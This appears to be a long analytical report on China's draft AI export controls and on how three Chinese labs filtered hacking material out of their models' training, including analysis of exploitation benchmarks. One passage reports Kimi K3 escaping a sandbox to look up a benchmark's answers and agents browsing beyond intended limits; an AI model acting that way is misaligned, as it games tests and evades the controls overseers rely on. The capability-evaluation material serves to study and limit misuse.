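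The structure of the draft suggests otherwise. Large models have their own entries, and the most capable ones are in the restricted class, with easy routes abroad. If hacking skill alone could move a model into the prohibited class, many of the models the ministries plan to license would be banned instead, and the promise of automatic licences for open-source releases would do little for the leading models it seems designed to help. The prohibited entry on agents also covers only those intended specifically or primarily for sensitive systems, so it would be odd to ban a general model because it could attack a power grid while licensing a general agent that could do the same.

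The narrower reading is therefore more likely. Under it, the ban would cover tools built to produce and disguise malware, and perhaps a model specially trained for that job, but not a general assistant that happens to be good at it. This is an inference from the draft's structure, though, and a cautious company might not want to rely on it. If it were wrong, the company could not fix the problem by applying for a licence.

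Calling a release open source would not exempt a prohibited technology from the ban. The ministry's answer on open source refers to "AI technologies" in general, which might suggest that even prohibited ones could get an automatic licence, but the Catalogue provides no licence of any kind for them. Akin and National Law Review both read the easing as applying only to the restricted entries.

The exclusion for technology that is already public applies to all the AI entries, including the prohibited ones, according to Akin. It protects people who pass on what others have published, but it doesn't cover a first release, according to National Law Review's reading of "already public". So if officials decided that a new model contained prohibited malicious-code technology, its developer could not lawfully put the weights online. If the developer did so anyway, the technology would be public, and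 the exclusion, read literally, would let everyone else export it. The final text may close that gap.

It is less certain how the rules would treat a model offered only as a service. The ministry's statement that apps and APIs fall outside the controls refers to restricted large models. Its reasoning, that nothing has moved abroad, would fit a prohibited technology equally well, but the ministry hasn't said that it applies.

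The restricted entry on vulnerability discovery is more likely to affect general models, because the three labs say they kept their models' skill at finding flaws. Removing offensive material and adding defensive training moves a model further from the ban but, if anything, closer to this entry. That makes little difference for a model with more than 2 trillion parameters, which would be restricted anyway, but a smaller model could need a licence it would otherwise avoid.

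### The registration duty already in force

One part of Announcement No. 48 is already in force. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology on the proposed list has had to register the export with the commerce ministry first. This requirement lasts until the revised Catalogue takes effect, and it covers exports that had begun but weren't complete on 16 October. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision that came with a temporary system like this, and thinks the ministry is collecting data to decide what to license.

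Registration is a filing and not a request for approval. The exporter has to work out for itself whether its technology is on the list. It must register in any of these cases:

- It transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad.
- It authorises someone abroad to use technology located in China, for instance by licensing model weights.
- The owner or actual controller of the technology changes to a foreign party.
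- The ministry has specifically required registration.

ChinaTalk connects the third case to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and that Meta agreed to buy in December 2025. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new rule, moving a company's headquarters abroad before selling it would no longer keep the sale outside the ministry's oversight.

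This list leaves open whether publishing weights worldwide counts as authorising someone abroad to use them. In substance, an open licence does that, since it gives permission to anyone anywhere. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may be meant for open-source releases and for code that companies share within their own group.

The registration duty also applies to the prohibited entries. Until the ministries finalise the ban, a company that wants to export an AI tool for disguising malware must register it, but Announcement No. 48 doesn't forbid the export. Other Chinese laws, or an entry already in the Catalogue, might forbid it.

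### Kimi K3.1 Pro, Hy4 and Qwen4-Max under the draft

The easiest way to apply these rules to the three models is to assume first that the ban on malicious-code technology doesn't cover them, then consider what would change if it did.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the size test regardless of its training compute or ranking. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, while the draft was open for comment, so it didn't need an export licence. It probably did have to register, because the model's core technology was on the list, the model's licence let people abroad use it, and the weights weren't public until Moonshot uploaded them. If the rules had been final by then, Moonshot would have needed only an automatic export licence.

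Now that the weights are public, they would fall outside the controls when the revised Catalogue takes effect. A hospital in Spain could download them, and a cloud company in Texas could sell access to them, without involving Beijing. The exclusion would cover only what Moonshot has published. Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to sell a foreign partner any training code it has kept private. It would also have to go through the automatic procedure for its next large model, because new weights are a new release. ChinaTalk noted in October that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

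Hy4 has about 770 billion parameters, well under half the size threshold. It probably falls below the compute threshold too, since China's largest known training runs used only a fifth of that amount. If Hy4 also ranked outside the top ten on every accepted measure, and no entry on agents, training data or vulnerability discovery covered it, Tencent could export it freely and would only have to register the contract. If it ranked in the top ten on even one measure, such as usage, its export would be restricted.

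This would make little difference to the public release that Tencent has promised, because even a restricted model would get an automatic licence. It would matter more if Tencent wanted to install an unpublished version of Hy4 for a bank in Indonesia. Tencent would need an ordinary licence if the model was in the top ten that day, and no licence otherwise.

Qwen4-Max has about 2.4 trillion parameters and is restricted for the same reason as K3.1 Pro. Alibaba hasn't published its weights, so the exclusion for public technology doesn't apply. Foreign customers could keep using the model on servers in China, because that is a service. Copying the weights to Alibaba's data centres in Singapore and elsewhere abroad would be an export, but would probably qualify for an automatic licence. Alibaba would need an ordinary licence to put Qwen4-Max on another company's cloud or a customer's own machines,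 and a letter of intent before it could hold substantive negotiations.

So on the likelier reading of the draft, none of the three models would be banned, and the model with secret weights would face more paperwork than the one anybody can download. This makes more sense if the large-model entries are mainly meant to protect trade secrets than if they are meant to control dangerous technology, since Moonshot has already given away the part of K3.1 Pro that a licence could protect.

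If officials instead decided that strong hacking skill made a model a prohibited technology, K3.1 Pro's published weights would still be exempt, because the exclusion for public technology also covers the prohibited entries. Tencent could not publish Hy4 if the ban took effect first and the model met the ban's thresholds. Alibaba could not install Qwen4-Max abroad, even on its own servers, and its service for foreign customers would depend on a question the ministry hasn't answered. Moonshot would have to keep its next model in China unless it left the model with too little hacking skill to meet the thresholds.

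### After the comment period

The ministry consulted major companies before publishing the draft. It then invited comments until 15 November on which technologies to add, the technical thresholds, the controls and the measures to ease exports (IT之家, 2026). Any of the numbers and definitions above could therefore still change.

An Akin article dated 20 November and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still called the additions a proposal after the consultation deadline. Both discuss the consultation as if it were still running, so they may have been written before it closed, which makes them weaker evidence of the additions' status after the deadline than their dates suggest.

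If the ministries move at about the same pace as in past revisions, the new Catalogue would appear between spring and autumn 2027, and the registration duty would remain in force until then. They published the draft of their 2025 changes in January of that year and the final version in July, and the revision before that took almost a year.

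## How did Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba change their models?

All three companies left some material out of their models' training, but each used a different rule to choose it. Moonshot removed security material in general and kept ordinary coding. Tencent left out particular techniques, such as writing exploits. Alibaba sorted tasks by purpose and removed those meant for attack.

Nearly everything known about these changes comes from the companies' short launch announcements. Even this much disclosure is unusual in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis found in October that the country's leading AI developers had published safety test results for only 3.6% (about 31) of the 857 models they had released, according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*.

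### Kimi K3.1 Pro: less security material, more training

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. Post-training is the work developers do on a model after the general training stages, and here it was largely reinforcement learning. Moonshot used far more computing power on this stage than it had for K3, and trained the model on hundreds of kinds of task at once.

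As Moonshot increased this training, the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The newsletter article *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), which gives the fullest account of this part of the launch post, reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security content in the general mid-training data and security tasks among the reinforcement learning environments.

The first could happen because large collections of code are full of security patches. A patch shows the flawed code next to the repaired code, often with a note on what an attacker could have done. A model trained on thousands of patches to write better programs also learns what exploitable code looks like.

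Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That is plausible for the mid-training data but less so for the reinforcement learning. A vulnerability-research task needs a flawed program and a scoring method that rewards the model for finding or using the flaw, so somebody must have made or acquired the task as a security exercise. They may have wanted a model that could check code for customers, or one that did well in as many fields as possible.

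Moonshot then removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. In the library example, it would keep an exercise in building the page that shows members their loans but remove one in finding the page's security flaw. Maier and The Indian Express describe the removed data as related to security or cyber matters in general, while Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, describes it as related to cyberattacks, which would be a narrower category. The broader description fits better because the removed data included vulnerability research, which defenders also do.

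The filter's effect depends partly on which version of K3 Moonshot started from. K3 already had some hacking skill, and leaving security material out of later training doesn't erase what a model has learned. If Moonshot started from the finished K3, the filter mainly limited what more the model could learn. The filter could have kept out more if Moonshot went back to a copy saved before mid-training.

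General training can also make a model better at hacking, even without any security material, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes over hundreds of commands is better at both ordinary tasks, such as building a website, and break-ins. The security company Irregular tested K3 in the summer and thought unreliability on long tasks held it back more than gaps in basic security knowledge. K3.1 Pro's extra training seems to have improved that reliability. IT之家 reported that K3 scored 4.5% below average for running commands reliably on Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions with AI agents, while K3.1 Pro scored 7.9% above average.

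That helps explain why K3.1 Pro is better at exploiting flaws than K3 despite the cuts. To measure the cuts' effect, Moonshot also trained a version without them. This unreleased version solved 90.5% of the tasks in an in-house exploitation test, against 81% for the released model.

### What "not extending the frontier" commits Moonshot to

Moonshot said it made the cuts because it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express. The frontier here means the best that any model can do, open or closed. An open-weight model could be much better at hacking than every other open-weight model and still meet this aim, as long as some closed model was better.

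The limit also rises over time, since Moonshot can release stronger models when American companies do. According to Maier, Moonshot claimed that closed models already available for at least three months were still better at hacking than K3.1 Pro. It isn't clear whether the company treats three months as a rule or was only describing this model. If it is a rule, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro would have met it without any filtering, because the UK's AI Security Institute had put them 4 to 7 months behind the leaders.

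K3.1 Pro comes closer to the limit than they did. In *Closing in on Mythos 5*, Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, put it only a few points below Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 on one important benchmark.

Comparing an open model with closed ones can also understate the risk of releasing it, because the makers of closed models can block a criminal's requests. An open release can therefore give attackers new abilities even when the model is no more capable than the best existing one.

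Moonshot argues that openness also helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review, and that it is better for these abilities to spread gradually. The argument is reasonable, since a hospital with twenty-year-old software may not be able to pay a specialist and may not want to send its code to somebody else's servers. But finding flaws in old code is vulnerability research, and Moonshot took vulnerability-research tasks out of the training, so defenders would have to rely on the skill that remains. The company acknowledges that K3.1 Pro can still identify flaws, though it says less well than other advanced models, according to ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026).

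Moonshot published the weights on time, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed. They are available for download on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The weights let outsiders test the model, but they don't reveal what was in its training data. Maier noted that the launch post gave no information about that data or the computing power used. To copy Moonshot's method, others would need to know how the company recognised security material and how much it removed.

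### Hy4: finding and fixing, but not breaking in

Tencent released Hy4 on the same day Moonshot released its weights. Sunil and Baptista reported that Tencent limited the model's security training to defensive uses and filtered out exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing.

Exploit development is the closest of these to an attack. Reverse engineering means working out how a program functions without its source code. Attackers use it to look for flaws in commercial software, while defenders use it to find out what data malware steals and where it sends it. A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner has agreed to in order to find the system's weaknesses.

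So a hospital could give Hy4 the source code of its own booking system and ask for a security review. It would probably get less help with a suspicious program that an employee had received by email, or with a scanner whose manufacturer keeps the code secret. Tencent accepted that loss for defenders in order to give attackers less. (If a hospital needed such help, it could still use another model or hire a specialist.)

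Before the new rule, Tencent had already released a preview of Hy4 in August, with open weights. According to Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* model page, the company built training data around the work of its own software engineers, game developers, finance analysts and security experts. Security work can include penetration testing and reverse engineering, but the description is too general to show whether the preview learned either. In a blind comparison that Tencent ran with 163 experts and 203 engineering tasks, the preview scored 2.99 out of 4, about the same as Kimi K3 at 2.94 and GLM-5.3 at 2.92. By Tencent's own measure, the preview was therefore already strong at general programming.

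If Tencent made the November model by training the preview further, Hy4 may have kept some of the preview's knowledge of attacks, unless Tencent applied the defensive rule to both versions from the beginning.

Tencent also assessed whether Hy4 could help with dangerous biology and concluded that it couldn't make harmful experiments meaningfully easier, Sunil and Baptista reported. Hy4 has substantial knowledge of biology but is weaker than some of the most advanced models at designing open-ended experiments, according to UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards*, relaying a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu. A model can answer textbook questions about a virus and still be of little help to someone who has to choose a method, interpret a failed result and decide what to try next.

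For cybersecurity, Tencent reported leaving material out, whereas its biology result is a limit that its testers found in the finished model. Such a limit may disappear in a later version as the model improves generally.

The cuts are mainly meant to stop people misusing a model, and they do less to stop a model taking unwanted actions on its own. In October, Tencent disclosed that AI agents it used to test other companies' models had shown unintended web-browsing behaviour. Researchers said agents linked to Tencent's cloud service had sought information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. Tencent said its own Hunyuan models weren't responsible and promised stricter control of agents' internet access. Moonshot had a similar problem in August, when Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) to look up a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin noted. A model with less hacking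 skill might find it harder to escape a sandbox, but strict limits on its internet access are a more direct protection.

At launch, people could use Hy4 only through Tencent's own services and applications, although one version of the Reuters report called it open-source. Tencent said it would release the weights together with a report on its safety tests. Reuters reported that this would happen "later", while UA.News reported that the weights and technical documentation would follow within days. It is unconfirmed whether Tencent has released them. The safety report could explain how Tencent filtered the data and what its specialists tested.

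### Qwen4-Max: sorting tasks by intent

Singh reported that Alibaba said it filtered the training data for Qwen4-Max by the intent of each task. It kept material for detecting, verifying and fixing vulnerabilities and removed material meant to strengthen the model's ability to attack.

This rule can treat two exercises differently even when they use the same code. In the library website example, an exercise has a defensive purpose if it asks the model to confirm, on a private copy, that one member can open another's page and then to fix the flaw. An exercise that rewards the model for using the same flaw to collect every member's records is offensive.

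The three companies' rules would lead to different decisions on some exercises. Suppose a model is given a program without its source code and must find an input that crashes it, then propose a repair. Moonshot would presumably remove this exercise as vulnerability research. Tencent would probably remove it too, because it requires reverse engineering, but might keep it if the source code were included. Alibaba would have reason to keep it either way, because the goal is a repair. If the goal were to take control of the program, all three would presumably remove the exercise.

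Alibaba's rule gives the model the most defensive practice, but it also lets in the most material useful to attackers, who, like defenders, have to find and trigger flaws.

Intent is also easier to judge in an exercise than in ordinary text, because an exercise has a goal and a score. A security researcher's article might explain a new exploit line by line so that administrators can protect themselves, but the same explanation would help an attacker. If Alibaba keeps such articles, the model learns the exploit, but if it removes them, the model loses some of the best available writing on defence.

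Alibaba also changed how it trains Qwen4-Max to write software. Training in software engineering normally rewards a model when its program works. Alibaba added security checks to these functionality tests, so the model has to write code that passes both to do well. In an exercise on the library site, a functionality test might log in as member 1041 and see whether the right loans appear. A page missing the access check would still pass. A security check would then use the same account to request member 1042's page, and the program would fail if the page opened.

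Alibaba named three types of flaw that these checks address. One is broken access control, the flaw in the library site. Another is code injection, in which an attacker types something into a form and the program runs it as a command. The third is memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it. Many browser attacks begin this way.

These checks should reduce the number of flaws in the programs Qwen4-Max produces, which matters now that AI writes so much of the world's new code. They are the only reported change that could protect people who never ask a model about security, because those people may use software that Qwen4-Max helped to write. The checks don't stop anyone from using the model for an attack.

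Alibaba used dedicated safety data and further training after the main stages to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its internal evaluations found no evidence that the model could substantially improve a user's ability to carry out dangerous tasks, according to Kiến Thức. On cybersecurity, too, the published evidence is mainly a conclusion by in-house experts that defence and safety had both improved.

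### Is closing Qwen4-Max a new restriction?

Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen4-Max, which looks like a new restriction compared with its previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reported that the company unveiled that model at the beginning of August and released its weights within a week. Quartz (2026) called it Alibaba's first open-weight model of that size.

Over a longer period, however, opening Qwen3.8-Max was an exception for Alibaba, which generally charged for access to its Max models and gave away smaller ones. The previous model, Qwen3.7-Max, was closed, as were Alibaba's other top models from late 2025 onwards, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max a few weeks after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 as the largest open-weight model yet, so competition may explain the exception.

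The simpler explanation for Qwen4-Max is that Alibaba has returned to its habit of keeping its best model closed and opening smaller ones. It sells access to its models through its cloud business, so it has an obvious reason to keep the best one for paying customers. It has also promised to release smaller Qwen4 models with open weights. Technical limits can't explain why Qwen4-Max is closed, since it has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same number as the model Alibaba opened in August.

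Safety could still have played a part in Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights. Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Overnight*, summarising a South China Morning Post report, described the model's strict cyber safeguards as an attempt to balance safety with open-source releases. But it didn't quote Alibaba saying it withheld the weights because hackers might misuse them. Without such a statement, or a change in how Alibaba treats its smaller models, there is little reason to read the decision as a new safety policy.

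Data filtering would matter most for the smaller models, because Alibaba won't be able to monitor or restrict downloaded copies. The filtering it announced was for Qwen4-Max. If Alibaba trains the smaller models on the same filtered data, they will lack the same information about attacks. Otherwise, users can't infer much about them from the claims about Qwen4-Max.

Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba each released a large open-weight model before announcing their cuts: Kimi K3, the Hy4 preview and Qwen3.8-Max, respectively. People can keep using and copying all three, and closing Qwen4-Max does not change that for Qwen3.8-Max.

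### Z.AI delayed the release instead

Z.AI had earlier dealt with the same problem differently. On 14 August, it warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios. It also carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before the weights came out.

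Such a warning is meant to give defenders a head start. The developer uses the model to look for flaws in important software and tells the people responsible for that software, who can then repair the flaws before attackers get the same model. This can work well for the flaws the developer finds, but it doesn't help with software that nobody checked, and two weeks is a short time for repairs. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and many users take longer to install the update.

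GLM-5.3 still had its hacking skills after the delay, and Anthropic's researchers found its refusals easy to get around. But defenders also got the full model, so a company can test its own network with GLM-5.3, the kind of work that Tencent left out of Hy4's training.

A developer can do both. Moonshot, for example, could have used its unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro to look for flaws in widely used software, reported them, and then published only the filtered version. It had time for something like this, since it offered K3.1 Pro through its own services for about eleven days before releasing the weights. But Moonshot presented the cuts to the training data as its main precaution.

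The table compares the four models. Its entries are based on the companies' own accounts of their work, except for the status of the weights.

| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hy4 | Qwen4-Max | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage changed | Mid-training and reinforcement learning | Training data; stage not specified | Training data, plus new checks in software-engineering training | Release, delayed for two weeks |
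| Material removed | Cyber-related data and vulnerability-research tasks | Exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing | Tasks meant to improve attacks | None reported |
| Material kept | General coding | Finding and fixing flaws | Detecting, verifying and fixing flaws | No cuts reported |
| Weights | Open since 4 November | Promised at launch; release unconfirmed | Closed; smaller open Qwen4 models promised | Open since August |
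| Evidence from the company | Launch post with an in-house test of versions with and without the cuts | Summary of in-house tests; safety report promised | Conclusions of an in-house expert review | Benchmark scores for finding and exploiting flaws |

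## How much hacking ability was removed, and who has checked?

Of the three companies, only Moonshot is reported to have given figures for its cuts. By its figures, the released Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's in-house exploitation test, compared with 90.5% for the version without the cuts.

Maier's newsletter, which he wrote with help from AI, gives the fullest description of the test. The tasks use recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system on most servers) and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the software run any code it chooses, with the usual protections against exploits switched on. Because of the hint, the test probably measures exploiting flaws better than finding them. It doesn't cover break-ins to whole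 networks.

The score fell by 9.5 percentage points. That is about a tenth of the unfiltered version's successes, but the failures doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. The odds of solving a task, meaning successes divided by failures, changed as follows:

without the cuts: 90.5 / 9.5 ≈ 9.5

with the cuts: 81.0 / 19.0 ≈ 4.3

So the cuts reduced the odds by a factor of about 2.2. On CAISI's scale, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten, that would be a loss of about 140 points:

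400 × log₁₀(9.5 / 4.3) ≈ 140

This is only an illustration, since CAISI uses other tests and adjusts for how difficult they are.

### The difference may be two tasks

Each of the five public scores on this test matches a whole number of tasks solved out of 21.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
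| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |

None of the reports includes the number of tasks, so 21 is an inference, but it is the simplest explanation of the scores. With 42 tasks, for example, all five models would have had to solve an even number, which has about a 1 in 32 chance.

Moonshot's model failed four of the 21 tasks with the cuts and two without them. If the two versions were equally good at exploiting flaws, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about a third of the time. It's still reasonable to think the cuts had some effect, because a model that has practised something less should be worse at it, but the test gives little indication of how large the effect was.

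The estimate of 140 points is just as fragile. The loss would have been about 60 points if the unfiltered version had solved one task fewer, and about 270 if it had solved one more.

This happens because both scores are close to the maximum. The unfiltered version failed only two tasks, so the test could barely measure any ability it had to carry out much harder exploits, and the cuts may have removed more ability than the scores suggest. They may also have removed less, because one unlucky task changes the odds a lot when scores are this high. A harder test, on which the unfiltered version solved about half the tasks, would have measured the loss better.

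Allowing three attempts also makes the difference look smaller. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the unfiltered version would succeed on about 54% of single attempts and the released version on about 42%, a gap of 12 points instead of 9.5. The released version would need five attempts to at least match the unfiltered version's success rate with three. But real tasks vary in difficulty, and a model that has never learned a necessary technique may fail however often it tries.

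The comparison also depends on how closely the two versions matched. The Indian Express calls the one without the cuts "similar", and Maier calls it a checkpoint. If it had more or less training than the released model, that explains some of the difference. Even two models trained in the same way on the same data can differ slightly by chance, and the reported comparison has only one model of each version.

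### Weaker than its twin, stronger than its predecessor

Constantin reported that Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the same tasks, so the released K3.1 Pro scored well over twice as high as the model it replaced. If there were 21 tasks, the additional training raised the number solved from 7 to 19, and Moonshot's cuts then lowered it to 17, removing a sixth of the gain.

Ding and Anderson attributed "scaled-down offensive abilities" to recent models from all three companies, but Moonshot's recent model still has far greater offensive abilities than its previous one.

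The increase is also much better established than the reduction. If K3 and K3.1 Pro were equally capable, a gap as large as the one between them would occur by chance less than once in 400 times. Comparing the versions with and without filtering tests whether filtering works, while the 81% shows how capable a model hackers can now download. Maier rightly calls that figure high for a model with public weights.

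Moonshot's test also doesn't measure skills that general training can improve, such as keeping track of a long attack and recovering from failed approaches. Irregular had already found K3 more consistent than GLM-5.2 at these skills. K3.1 Pro could therefore be considerably better than K3 at working its way through a company's network, where many steps need no new exploit.

There is also no published comparison showing how much the cuts hurt defenders. Moonshot could have tested both versions on finding and repairing flaws, or on writing ordinary code. The launch-post results that IT之家 reprinted include dozens of benchmarks for the released model but none for the unfiltered one. K3.1 Pro's high scores show that it still programs well, but the unfiltered version may have been better.

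### Do the cuts show up next to other models?

If filtering had removed a lot of hacking skill, K3.1 Pro might do noticeably worse on hacking tests than its general coding ability would suggest. Moonshot's figures, reprinted by IT之家, allow a rough check. Terminal-Bench tests how well models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, and its science edition does the same for scientific work. ExploitGym is a benchmark that Moonshot lists under cybersecurity. All figures are percentages.

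| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.7 | 41.8 | 42.3 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 15.7 | 63.3 | 68.1 |
| ExploitBench | 74.7 | 54.4 | – | 91.0 | 100 |
| ExploitGym | 20.7 | 15.0 | – | 34.5 | 42.4 |
| Moonshot's in-house exploitation test | 81.0 | 57.1 | 85.7 | – | – |

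Compared with the American models, K3.1 Pro looks weaker at hacking than at general work. It almost equals Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench but is 16 points behind on ExploitBench. It beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench but trails it by 25 points on ExploitBench. These gaps are consistent with a deliberate cut, but K3.1 Pro may simply be an uneven model. It is also 25 points behind Opus 5.5 on the science tasks, and nobody has suggested that Moonshot removed science from its training.

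Compared with Z.AI's GLM-5.3, however, K3.1 Pro has no obvious gap in hacking. Z.AI reported no cuts to that model's training, yet K3.1 Pro leads it by about 24 points on Terminal-Bench, 20 on ExploitBench and 24 on Moonshot's own test.

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is far behind K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench but one task ahead on Moonshot's in-house exploitation test. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have led by one task. Yet V4.1-Flash scored 0% when Anthropic tested models on taking control of programs, while GLM-5.3, which it beats easily on Moonshot's test, scored 4%. Moonshot tested a version labelled 1017, perhaps a release from 17 October, so DeepSeek may have improved the model after Anthropic's test. Otherwise, the two tests must measure rather different skills, which would be one more reason not to judge a model's hacking ability by a single in-house benchmark.

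ExploitBench is more useful for judging Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The leading US models scored 76% in the British and American government tests in July, and Moonshot's October figure for K3.1 Pro was 74.7%. The claim is therefore plausible, but the gap is only 1.3 percentage points, and the testers may have used different tools and limits.

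Outsiders can run ExploitBench on K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot did not develop the benchmark and the model's weights are now public. Maier objects that outsiders cannot check the comparison with closed models because it relies on an internal benchmark. That is true of Moonshot's in-house test, but the reprinted list gives no closed model's score on that test. Maier also cautions that Moonshot ran its own model at the highest effort setting and took its rivals' scores from several sources, including leaderboards, other companies' publications and its own runs. That caution applies to the ExploitBench results until others run the test.

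### What Tencent and Alibaba reported

The Tencent specialists said they saw no sign of higher hacking risks from Hy4, but Sunil and Baptista don't give any scores or say what Hy4 was compared with. If the specialists compared it with models that anyone could already use, Hy4 could have been as good at building exploits as GLM-5.3 and still have passed.

UA.News adds that the review found no significant concerns in "the tested areas", but does not list them. A review that tested only the ability to find flaws in source code, for example, would miss most of what Tencent says it left out of training. Tencent could have compared Hy4 with the preview it published in August, or trained a second version without the restrictions, as Moonshot did, but no such comparison has been reported. The safety report Tencent promised along with the weights may contain one.

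Alibaba's experts concluded that Qwen4-Max had become better at defence and safer against offensive use, but it is unclear from the reports whether the experts tested it with its refusals in place. If they did, refusals alone could explain the improvement in safety.

Alibaba did report one security-related test result. Qwen4-Max was better than its predecessor at writing secure code, according to La Opinión's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA con nuevas barreras de seguridad*, which gives no score. Such a test checks for flaws in the programs a model writes. The result suggests that the security checks Alibaba added to the model's training worked, though the ability to avoid a flaw may also help a model recognise one in other people's software.

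The coverage has no before-and-after figures for hacking ability, though it has them for cost. La Opinión reported that the average cost of a task in one of Alibaba's internal tests fell from $4.43 with the previous model to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max.

Alibaba also reported no evidence of substantial uplift, the term safety researchers use for a model's help with dangerous tasks. One way to measure uplift is to give two groups of people the same task, one with the model and one with only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare how far they get. The result depends heavily on who takes part, because a model could help beginners a great deal and experts hardly at all, or the reverse if its output needs an expert to correct it. Kiến Thức doesn't report how Alibaba ran its evaluations. It mentions the finding directly after the model's protections against chemical, biological, radiological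 and nuclear threats, so the finding may not cover hacking.

SemiAnalysis counted published safety results for 3.6% of Chinese models, but companies may well test models without publishing the results. The count also appears to give every release the same weight. Developers often publish one model in many sizes and versions, so the share among flagship models could be quite different. Tencent's and Alibaba's announcements gave a conclusion without any scores, which SemiAnalysis may or may not count as published results.

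### Has anyone outside the companies tested the models?

As of early December 2026, no outside test of how well K3.1 Pro or Hy4 can hack appears to have been published. When Qwen4-Max launched, La Opinión noted that nobody had independently verified Alibaba's safety results, and it is unclear whether anyone has since.

In July, the two government institutes published their findings on K3 a week after Moonshot put it online. They have not published findings on K3.1 Pro, which has been online for six weeks and whose weights have been public for a month. UK AISI may be testing it now, since it planned to run its full set of tests on K3 only after Moonshot had released the weights. Those tests include simulated networks, so they would cover the long attacks that Moonshot's test leaves out.

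Outsiders have rated the models' general abilities. K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, which drew on more than 17,500 sessions with real users. IT之家 reported that it performed 5.1% better than the average model there, compared with 0.9% for K3. This supports Moonshot's claim that the model improved across the board, but the ranking doesn't measure hacking.

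Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. The article also says that Chinese models are falling short of expectations in cybersecurity in particular. Its evidence is Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3, an older model without reported cuts, so that estimate can't show what filtering did to the newer models.

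Outsiders can check some of the three models more thoroughly than others. Anyone with enough computing power can test K3.1 Pro against K3, whose weights are also public, to measure how much better it has become at hacking. They can't repeat Moonshot's own comparison, because the company never released the version without the cuts. They will be able to test Hy4 in the same way once its weights are available. They can test Qwen4-Max only through Alibaba's service, where they often couldn't tell a missing skill from a refusal unless Alibaba switched off the safeguards for them.

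## Can leaving material out of training remove a skill for good?

Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro with and without security material. Other researchers have run similar experiments with medicine, viral proteins, chess and a programming language. Their models were far smaller, but they also measured how much further training it takes to bring the missing skill back, which Moonshot hasn't reported. In most of their experiments, it took surprisingly little.

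### How a filter works

A developer first has to define the unwanted material. For hacking, it could use the categories in *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark that splits security work into analysis, proof of concept and exploit, and drop only the exploits. For an old flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, the proof of concept only makes PHP crash, while a public exploit lets an attacker run commands on the server. But people who publish this code use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently, so a filter based on their labels would keep some exploits and drop some harmless proofs of concept.

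The developer then has to apply the definition to hundreds of millions of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for text related to biological weapons. They had a language model list telling terms from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A classifier, a small model trained on almost 200,000 labelled examples, estimated how likely each of the others was to be unwanted. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power they used for training.

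The strictest version of this filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the term list had caught, about 8% of the general training documents. A milder version used the classifier in the last stage of training. In that stage, the researchers replaced the removed documents with others that contained the listed terms but that the classifier had labeled harmless, so that the model still trained on about as much science.

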